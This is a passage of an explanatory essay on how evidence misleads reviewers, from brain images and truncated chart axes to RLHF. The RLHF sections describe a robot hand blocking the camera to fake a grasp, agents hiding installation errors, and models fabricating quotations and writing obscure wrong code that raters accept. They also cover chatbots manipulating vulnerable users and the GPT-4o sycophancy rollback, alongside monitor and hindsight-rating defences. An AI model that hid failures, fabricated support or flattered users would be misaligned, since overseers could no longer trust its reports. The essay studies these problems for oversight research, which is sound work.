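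Other writers cited the finding widely and often exaggerated it. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, set out to build on it but had trouble reproducing it. They repeated the third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people. Their results and the original data together showed that a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment. Individual experiments ranged from a fall of 0.06 to a rise of 0.32, a spread that chance could plausibly explain.

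Michael and colleagues checked whether people had become more skeptical of neuroscience since 2008. They repeated another experiment from that year, in which neuroscience language had made bad explanations of psychological findings more satisfying, and the effect replicated. Across the original and five new experiments, the wording raised satisfaction by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.57. As a share of the scale, the wording had nearly three times as much effect as the brain image.

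Munoz (2013), writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, reports that Cayce Hook and Martha Farah reached a similar conclusion in their own experiments, that neuroscience may be especially persuasive but not necessarily because of the images. Michael and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the images had little effect. A scan may not make the article easier to follow for readers who can't interpret it. Or the article's neuroscience language may already have persuaded readers, leaving little for the image to add.

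### A graph that repeated the text

In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink, of Cornell University's Food and Brand Lab, reported an experiment in which people read a description of a medication, and some also saw a graph that contained no new information. Newswise's *Blinded by non science* reports that 96.6 percent of those who saw the graph believed the medication was effective, compared with 67.7 percent of those who read only the text. The experiment had only 61 participants, according to Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, so if the groups were about equal in size, the difference amounted to roughly nine people.

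Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the graph had helped people understand how well the drug worked. If so, some of the people it persuaded had good reason to believe the claim. They ran four replications with 623 people on two crowdsourcing platforms. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less so. The chart seemed to improve understanding, but probably by very little. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the original study.

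Wansink's wider record is another reason for caution. Discover's *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper* (2018) describes a BuzzFeed investigation that found he had manipulated data to produce results the media would like. Journals had retracted several of his papers and corrected more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Annenberg Science Media Monitor* groups these retractions with cases of malfeasance or fraud, and contrasts them with a retraction for honest error.

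The paper on graphs was not among those retracted when Discover wrote about it in March 2018. Tal told the magazine that he had designed, run and analyzed the study himself, and that another researcher had obtained the same results from one of his datasets. Reanalyzing the same data can rule out a calculation mistake, but it cannot show that new participants would respond the same way. The replications are better evidence because they tested new participants, about ten times as many as in Tal and Wansink's experiment.

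### AI-made images that looked like proof

In all three lines of research, the picture gave people no real reason to believe the claim. By contrast, a genuine photograph of a flooded airport would be strong evidence for a headline about the flood. AI image generators can now produce photographs like this of events that never happened.

For an experiment in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (November 2025), Guo, Zhong and Hu collected 20 photograph-like images made with Midjourney, an AI image generator, and wrote a false news headline to match each one. They mixed these with 20 true headlines and their real photographs, avoiding politics and health.

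The 212 participants, all living in the United States, first rated how realistic and how surprising each image was. They then saw the headline and rated how much evidence the image provided for it. In a second round, they rated how much they believed each headline, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

People believed false headlines more when they had found the images realistic and thought they provided strong evidence. Each extra point of realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point of evidence strength with 0.29 points more. Belief did not vary with how surprising the image was.

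These figures do not show that the images caused the belief. Guo and colleagues did not pair the same headline with more and less realistic versions of an image, and no group saw the headlines without images. The participants' own ratings also overlap with the outcome, because the headlines described what the images showed, and anyone who thought an image was a real photograph had already partly accepted the headline.

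The experiment also pointed to a possible remedy, which is to have people rate the images before judging the headlines. Guo and colleagues recruited another 150 people, who judged the headlines without rating the images first. This group gave the false headlines an average of 4.41, compared with 4.14 in the group that had rated the images. Belief in true headlines was almost the same, at 4.78 and 4.81. The gap between true and false headlines was therefore 0.37 points for people who hadn't rated the images and 0.67 for those who had, which suggests that the second group was better at telling true headlines from false ones and not just more suspicious in general.

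That result is preliminary. The difference for false headlines was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.041). The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways. On the other hand, people who rated the images had already seen the headlines once, and repetition normally makes people more likely to believe a headline.

Telling participants which headlines were false had a much larger effect. Average belief in the false headlines fell from 4.14 to 2.13, and image realism no longer predicted belief. But participants were asked to base their answers on these corrections, so the drop mainly shows that they had read and remembered them.

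The evidence supports treating decorative pictures and pictures that seem to prove a claim as different problems. Decorative pictures have had effects ranging from almost nothing, for brain scans and graphs, to a few percentage points, for photographs beside unfamiliar claims. Pictures that seem to prove a claim can have much larger effects. In the experiment by Nash and colleagues on simple actions, clips that seemed to prove a false event added about six times as much influence as the usual truthiness effect, although the two kinds of study measured different things. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of picture with the same claims and the same measure.

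The distinction also depends on what the viewer knows. A programmer may see the screenshot of the payroll page as decoration, while a manager who has never used the program takes it as proof that the overtime figures are right.

### Charts with misleading axes

A chart with correct numbers and accurate labels can still lead its reader to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an agent reports that a change raised a program's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent. If a bar chart's vertical axis starts at zero, the second bar is 2.5 percent taller than the first. If the axis starts at 79, the second bar is three times as tall.

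Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues (2021), in *Truncating bar graphs persistently misleads viewers*, ran five studies on bar graphs whose axis did not start at zero. People judged the difference between two bars to be larger on these graphs, and 83.5 percent of participants showed the effect. It persisted after the researchers had taught people how such axes mislead. Doctoral students in quantitative fields were susceptible too, so ordinary technical training is not a reliable defense.

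Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2020), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, found that starting the vertical axis above zero made differences look larger even when the chart's design made the truncation obvious. They advise designers to choose a scale that suits the size of difference that would be meaningful in practice, rather than always starting at zero. A one-degree rise in the Earth's average temperature matters, but it would be almost invisible on a chart that started at zero.

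Other distortions can reverse a reader's conclusion. *How Deceptive Are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey, Rall and colleagues, 2015) included a chart with larger values placed lower on the vertical axis. Most people who saw it got the direction of the trend wrong.

Checking the data behind such a chart would not reveal the misleading axis, because the data are correct, unlike those in a plot that an AI agent has made up. An overseer can guard against a misleading axis by reading the numbers and deciding, before looking at the bars, how large a difference would matter. In the example above, the overseer would decide whether two percentage points of accuracy are worth having, which does not depend on the height of the bars.

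## A simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball

In the experiments on photographs and charts, researchers chose or made the pictures that misled people. Training on human ratings can also produce misleading pictures that nobody designed. An early example is from 2017, when researchers were first using this training on large neural networks.

### The hand and the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behavior. People chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said they couldn't compare them, usually within three to five seconds. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, as in RLHF for chat assistants. The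 method needed little human effort. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

The same announcement reports a failure in training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People judged its attempts on video, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. OpenAI did not report how often this fooled people.

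The video was a genuine recording, but the camera angle made it impossible to tell whether the hand was touching the ball. The screenshot in the payroll example had the same weakness.

This behavior could arise without any intention to deceive. An agent trained this way starts by moving at random, and some of those movements would have put the hand in front of the ball. A rater who mistook such a clip for a grasp would prefer it to one in which the hand was clearly far from the ball. The reward model would then give similar positions higher scores, and reinforcement learning would make them more common. This process requires only the raters' choices between clips, not any information about what they believe.

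Errors caused by the camera angle did more damage than ordinary carelessness would have, because the same hand position can fool raters every time. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10 percent of the time, but random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. The lines made a real grasp look different from a fake one. Asking raters to be stricter could not have done that. OpenAI published no comparison of raters' accuracy with and without the lines, and the fix only works for mistakes about depth.

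### Credit for what seems to have happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) presents a mathematical theory of what happens when raters see only part of an agent's behavior. The agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Each run produces a sequence of events, s, whose true value to the rater is the return, G(s). The rater sees only an observation, o, such as a video clip or a log.

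Different events can produce the same observation, so the rater has to consider what might have happened. The credit that the rater gives an observation is the average value of the possibilities, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is:

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to the events s after seeing o. Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss 0. A rater who is 80 percent sure that a clip shows a grasp gives it 0.8 credit, wherever the hand really was.

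When the rater compares two observations, the chance of picking each one follows the same kind of formula as the standard reward model, with credit in place of the model's score. A reward model fitted to enough of these choices will therefore learn the rater's credit, G_obs, rather than the true return, G. Training then favors the policy with the highest average credit, J_obs, although the developers wanted the one with the highest average return, J.

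For any single run, the rater's mistake is one of two errors:

Overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

Underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaged over all of a policy's runs, the two errors account for the entire gap between how well the policy seems to perform and how well it does perform:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two failures. Each compares a policy with a reference policy, usually the best one available.

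- **Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher overestimation error than the reference and also earns more credit (J_obs).
- **Overjustification** means that the policy has a lower underestimation error than the reference but also a lower true return (J).

Overjustification is the less intuitive of the two, because it is normally good to give a rater a more accurate picture. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning with the advisor. If the student describes the work for the full hour, the advisor learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

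The main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observation. Suppose training finds a policy that earns the most possible credit but is not truly the best, and the best policy earns less credit. Compared with the best policy, the trained policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because it has more credit and a lower return, so the difference between them, J_obs − J, must be larger. This difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, so the trained policy must have a higher overestimation error (E⁺), a lower underestimation error (E⁻) or both.

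### Two agents and an installation log

In an invented example, two agents install software, and the rater sees only the log. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. The honest agent succeeds 70 percent of the time and shows its errors when it fails. The other agent succeeds 60 percent of the time and suppresses error messages, so its log is always clean. The rater thinks an installation with a clean log has a 90 percent chance of having succeeded, so the rater gives a clean log 0.9 and a log with errors 0.

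| Agent | True return (J) | Average credit (J_obs) | Overestimation (E⁺) | Underestimation (E⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows its errors | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Hides its errors | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

The rater gives the honest agent 0.9 for each success and 0 for each failure, an average of 0.63. This undervalues each success by 0.1, for an underestimation error of 0.07. The agent that hides its errors gets 0.9 on every run. It fails on 40 percent of its runs, and the rater overvalues each failure by 0.9, for an overestimation error of 0.36. Training favors this agent because its average score is higher, even though it fails more often.

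This is deceptive inflation, because the second agent has a higher overestimation error and more credit. It also technically fits the definition of overjustification, since the agent's underestimation error and true return are both lower. But the underestimation error is lower only because the agent has fewer successes for the rater to undervalue, not because it has done anything to inform the rater.

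A better-informed rater might not solve the problem. If half the logs came from each agent, 76.5 percent of the clean logs would follow a successful installation. A rater who knew this would lower the credit for a clean log to 0.765. The honest agent would then average about 0.54 and the other agent 0.765. As long as a clean log earns more than an error log, the agent that always produces clean logs will score higher. Lang and colleagues use a similar example to prove that sometimes no pattern of choices by the rater would lead training to the best policy.

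A rater who knew which agent produced each log, and how both agents behave, would credit the honest agent's clean logs with 1 and the other agent's clean logs with 0.6. The average credits would then match the true returns of 0.70 and 0.60. Lang and colleagues prove that average credits match true returns for any rater who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about the environment, but they describe those conditions as unrealistic.

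### When the rater is too suspicious

Lang and colleagues analyze installation tasks of their own. In one, an agent installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip and can then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on the chip. It can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try CUDA with error messages hidden. Installing the drivers is worth 1 point and installing CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and in their tests hiding the failure loses another 1. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

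When CUDA is likely enough to work that the agent should try it, training teaches the agent to hide errors unless the rater is very suspicious. To prevent this with these values, the rater must think there is more than an 83 percent chance that a silent log hides a failure.

But that much suspicion causes trouble when the agent should stop. Suppose CUDA has only a 10 percent chance of installing correctly. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, while trying CUDA is worth −2.5 on average. A rater who is 90 percent sure that a silent log hides a failure gives stopping a credit of −4.4. Training therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure earns more credit than a silent log. This is a clearer case of overjustification, since the agent does worse work to avoid seeming to hide something.

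In another task, the agent installs the Python library NumPy using a command that normally logs only errors. If the rater tends to assume that a silent log means the agent skipped the installation, training can teach the agent to produce a long log that the rater would prefer not to see. Overseers who demand proof of every step might likewise get evidence that takes more effort to produce and read than it is worth.

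### Assumptions about the rater

The theory assumes that a rater assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could explain an observation, works out the average value of those sequences, then chooses with some random noise. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't do this. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. The theory also assumes a single rater with fixed values, whose beliefs don't change as the policy changes. A real rater who discovered several hidden failures might stop trusting clean logs.

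The theorem describes the end point of training, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that earns the maximum possible credit. Developers usually stop well before that point, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model also helps keep the policy from reaching it. Still, the same argument applies to any two policies where one earns more credit but has a lower true return, including the two invented agents.

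The theory gives little indication of how large the errors will be. An overestimated policy can also still be a good one. Lang and colleagues construct small cases in which the best policy looks better than it is, and others in which an inferior policy looks worse than it is. An overseer who discovers that an agent's work is less impressive than it seemed therefore cannot conclude that a better agent was available.

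Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend on the state of the environment and not directly on the agent's actions, a simplification that matters especially for agents that report on their own work. They deliberately exclude cases such as an agent that manages someone's investments and falsely tells them the investments are growing. The theory covers log files, which can count as part of the environment, but it doesn't fully cover an agent's written claims of success. Other researchers have looked for the same incentive in language models trained on human approval, but their findings are disputed.

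### Working backward from mistaken feedback

A learning system with information about what the rater believed could, in principle, correct for the rater's mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains the idea using the robot hand. Suppose a rater approves of a clip in which the hand is only in front of the ball, believing that the hand is holding it. A system with information about that belief can treat the approval as evidence that the rater values grasping, and then reward real grasps instead of hands that block the camera.

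Even when a system is given the rater's beliefs, however, it can still infer the wrong values. In the invented installation example, the rater takes a clean log to mean a 90 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, and scores it 0.9 higher than an error log. That difference fits the intended values, in which success is worth 1 and any failure is worth 0. But it fits equally well if success is worth 0 and a hidden failure is worth 9, because 10 percent of 9 is also 0.9. A system that used the second set of values would train agents to fail and hide it.

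More comparisons of the same logs could not rule out the wrong values, because the wrong and intended values predict exactly the same choices. If the system also assumes that a failure is equally bad whether or not the agent hides it, only the intended values fit. Letting the rater see and judge some of the hidden failures would also rule out the wrong values.

Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty the ambiguity, and they show exactly when it disappears. Let **B** be the table of the rater's beliefs and **Γ** the rule that adds up rewards for individual states into returns for whole sequences. The system can recover the true return, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best, if and only if

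ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}

Ker **B** contains every change to the returns that leaves all the rater's credits the same, and im **Γ** contains every change that some set of rewards for individual states could produce. If the two have only the zero change in common, just one set of returns fits the feedback, and small errors in the system's model of the rater's beliefs lead to only small errors in the returns it infers.

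Lang and colleagues tried this correction on the CUDA and NumPy tasks with a simulated rater, and gave the system an exact model of the rater's beliefs. Standard RLHF selected an inferior policy in all four settings. The corrected method selected the best policy in three of them, although they attribute one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. The correction can therefore work under ideal conditions, but nobody knows a real person's beliefs that exactly.

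### Later work on beliefs and monitoring

Lang and Forré try to make the approach more realistic by supposing that raters think in terms of a few features, such as whether a piece of code is valid, simple, free of syntax errors or vulnerable to attack. In one of their examples, a rater scores four pieces of code and misses the only security vulnerability. The scores therefore contain no information about how the rater feels about vulnerabilities, and are consistent with a reward function that encourages vulnerabilities.

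Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the rater does notice, removes the ambiguity. The rater can still miss the first vulnerability, as long as the system's model of the rater accounts for this. Lang and Forré also prove that the model doesn't need to be exact. A broader model works if it can represent the rater's true values and beliefs and leaves no ambiguity. They propose building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

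Raters also have beliefs about what an agent will be able to do after training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities affected which behavior they preferred. A rater might choose the faster of two routes because they expect the trained agent to follow it perfectly. If the agent will make mistakes on that route, preferring the slower one could produce a better policy. Showing the rater everything that happened would not correct this error, because the error is about what the agent will do later.

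Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that modeling beliefs is impractical for open-ended work because someone must specify the beliefs by hand. They instead give the full record of an agent's actions to a second AI model, the monitor, which earns points for correctly exposing deception. A separate verifier checks the monitor's accusations, and the agent loses reward when the verifier confirms one.

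In the invented installation example, a fine of 0.7 for each hidden failure would lower the second agent's average credit from 0.90 to 0.62, just below the honest agent's 0.63. This assumes the monitor finds every hidden failure. If it found only half, the fine would have to be almost twice as large.

Li and colleagues prove that their method eliminates deception under certain conditions, including a large enough penalty and a verifier whose errors stay below a set limit. They tested it on role-playing, question answering and online shopping. In role-playing, it reduced deception by 26 percent more than the best competing method. The method still helped when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. But the agents were small language models with four to eight billion parameters, and the method depends on the monitor having a complete and accurate record.

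AI models that judge robot videos can make mistakes much like those of the raters in 2017. *RoboReward* (2026) describes errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed partly to estimate a robot's progress on a task. The model gave five out of five to a video that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel and not clearly placed on it. It gave only two to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. During training, the first kind of error can reinforce the wrong behavior, and the second weakens the reward for getting it right.

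The information needed to catch a false success depends on the task. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated episodes that a robot had marked as successful, some of them wrongly. Data from the robot's joints revealed almost all of the false successes when the task was to transfer an object, but only some when it was to insert one object into another. Reliably catching the rest required video.

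## A disputed experiment on training models with human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models can learn to fool raters as the robot hand did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They showed people answers and programs that models wrote before and after reinforcement learning, and found that training made wrong work harder to catch. The paper appeared at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. Three researchers who reran part of the experiment have since argued that faults in the training setup caused much of the effect.

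### Two tasks with known answers

Wen and colleagues needed tasks with reliable correct answers, or gold labels, so they could tell when raters were wrong. For reading, they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answer. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithm problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

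Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for training the reading model. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated what raters do. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 if it didn't. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's. The correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

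Thirty-five people from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged the answers to reading questions. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments, and Wen and colleagues had already dropped applicants who agreed blindly or worked carelessly. The raters did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

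After training, raters approved more of the work in all three setups, although the models were hardly more accurate.

| Task and reward | False acceptance before | False acceptance after | All rater errors before | All rater errors after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 points |
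| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The paper's headline figures, in the top and bottom rows, are increases in false acceptance of 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increases.

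Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model was trained, so the results don't depend on a few gullible raters. The programming result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049) because it rests on ten people. Raters also tried at least as hard as before, using the full three minutes on reading questions and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

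The Chatbot Arena figures also make it possible to work out which kind of error increased. Out of every 100 answers, let A be the wrong answers that raters accepted and R the right answers that they rejected. Then

rater errors = A + R

approval − accuracy = A − R

Rater errors rose by 7.4 percentage points, approval rose by 9.4 and the model's accuracy fell by 1.8. As shares of all answers, wrong answers that raters approved therefore rose by 9.3 points, and right answers that they rejected fell by 1.9. If raters had only become more lenient, they would also have rejected far fewer right answers. The pattern is closer to the errors of the hypothetical reviewer misled by a fabricated log, so telling these raters to be stricter would have led them to reject many right answers.

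Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward depended on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

### Quotations and code that persuaded raters

The reading model invented quotations both before and after training. Before training, they were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, which exposed the fabrication. One question was about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The untrained model gave a vague economic argument for the wrong answer. The trained model chose the same answer and supported it with what Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated statistics, including a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The rater agreed, citing the "statement and statistics in the article."

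Other quotations came from the passage but did not support the answer. When the trained model was asked whether characters called the Belphins were robots or an alien race, it wrongly chose aliens and quoted the line "We come from beyond the stars," which could also be true of robots. A rater who looked up the quotation would have found it, and might have trusted the argument more as a result.

Training also removed contradictions. The untrained model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and raters had used this as a sign that something was wrong.

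Training changed the model's wrong programs in similar ways. In one example, the untrained model's program passed 58.3 percent of the APPS tests and the trained model's only 26.8 percent. The rater noticed that the better program was wrong, because its main logic was in a short, separate function where the mistake was easy to see. The worse program had tangled loops and conditions, so the rater relied on a few simple tests, and the program passed them all. Across the experiment, wrong programs from the trained model had fewer separate functions and more complicated branching. They also had fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

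Wen and colleagues also tried to catch the wrong programs automatically, with a detector that examines a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On the model trained with the two easy tests, it did little better than guessing.

### Missing stories in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment. They reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward, using the original code, and at first saw the same pattern, with reward rising while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave the same letter, whether A or B, about 98 percent of the time, which a model learning to answer the questions would not do.

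The code contained a likely explanation. In both versions of the reading experiment, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't tell an invented quotation from a real one. The model in training received only the story's opening, because the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened passages, and found that for about 86 to 88 percent of the questions, the shortened passage didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

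Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. But it also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did see part of it, so a reader could easily take the omission for shorthand.

They then repaired the setup by giving both models the full story. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1, because the original Llama 2 could not take in such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. After these changes, accuracy rose during training from about 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing, to over 70 percent.

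This rerun covered only one of the three setups and changed several things at once. To separate their effects, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but took the full stories away again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the stories must account for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as reward rose, so the newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference.

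More importantly, they did not repeat the human study. Higher accuracy does not show that raters can easily catch the remaining wrong answers. Suppose the repaired training cut the number of wrong answers from 50 to 28 in every 100, but still raised the share of wrong answers that raters accepted from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. Raters would then accept slightly fewer wrong answers overall, about 20 instead of 23, but each wrong answer would be much more likely to get past them.

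### What remains of the result

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team answered that the limits were deliberate. The team said it withheld the article from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article. It also said that popular training software often cuts off long texts, and that the researchers had never instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so.

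The comparison with hurried raters is partly fair. At an ordinary reading speed, a rater can read perhaps a fifth of a typical QuALITY passage in three minutes. But the rater can at least search the passage for a suspicious quotation, while the reward model was not given the passage at all. Wen's team took the idea from an earlier study whose judges also lacked the full story, but those judges had other help, such as an automatic check on quotations.

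The paper's description of its method as a standard RLHF pipeline is harder to defend, because a developer training a model to answer questions about documents would normally let both models see the documents. The reading experiment is better understood as a test of what happens when a reward cannot depend on the truth, as in the formal account of the robot hand. It is a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

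However, Chandna and colleagues go slightly too far in arguing that the model had no chance of learning to answer correctly. Its accuracy on the reading task improved in the control run, where the reward depended on correct answers. The raters' scores also stand, because the critique gives no reason to doubt how Wen and colleagues collected them. Raters who had the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained on human approval.

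The critique of the programming result is weaker. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the critics did not retrain a model on this task, and they doubted that the limits explained most of the effect. If the control run had the same limits, they can't explain why false acceptance rose so much more with the flawed reward than in the control run.

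The programming result has other weaknesses. It rests on ten raters, and the reward was a pair of tests instead of a model trained on human choices. The result supports the claim that people more often accept a model's wrong code when developers have trained the model against the few easy checks that people usually make, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

Evidence from published models is consistent with a wider problem but doesn't prove one. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of openly available models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some versions had only been trained to predict text, while others had gone through post-training, the later stages that turn such a model into an assistant. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8 to 56.7 percent. A simple scoring model based only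 on surface features of the citations rated the post-trained answers higher 86 percent of the time, because they contained more citations.

Naboulsi's answer to whether reward caused the fabrications is "possibly, but not proven." Assistants learn to follow instructions, so a model with no source to offer may invent one because the user asked for it. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and comparing the results. Wen and colleagues made that comparison, so their experiment should be repeated with its faults fixed rather than discarded.

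### Approval from users of a released chatbot

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in released products, but in cases where companies trained models on the approval of ordinary users rather than paid raters. Users judge answers to their own questions, often about their own lives, and nobody gives them instructions or checks their work.

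One of the critics had already studied this risk. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of 100 conversations from such a system would see, on average, only two with vulnerable users.

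In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

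The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

User approval then misled OpenAI a second time, when it decided whether to release the update. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. The automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on user approval, and flattery that gets a thumbs-up in training will probably get one in a trial too.

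This case is good evidence that approval can be a bad guide, but weaker evidence about what caused the problem. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The problem was also mostly in the model's manner, so we can learn little from it about invented quotations or code that passes easy tests.

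OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give expert testers' impressions more weight, and to block a release over bad behavior even when users like the model. It did not report whether these measures would have stopped the April update.

### Ratings given after the outcome

A thumbs-up given right after a conversation partly reflects what the user expects to happen next, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the rating once the rater knows how things turned out. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could harm people, so they simulate the consequences with an AI model. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

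The main test is set in an online shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see every feature of every product, but the customer can't. The customer decides what to buy, if anything. A simulation then reveals whether the purchase has the required feature, and the rater judges the chatbot only after that.

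A chatbot trained this way gains little by raising false hopes, because its claims cannot change what the simulation shows about the product. The simulation can be imperfect, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer and so don't reward lying.

Liang and colleagues used a score they call true utility to measure how well customers actually did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800 therefore scores 0.8.

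AI models played the customers and raters during training. On a scale from −1 to 1, one chatbot trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, while its customers' true utility fell to −0.71. Training the same chatbot on hindsight ratings lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. The other chatbot correctly told the customer that none of the options had it.

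The researchers then tested two such chatbots on 200 people, half using each chatbot, in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
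|---|---|---|
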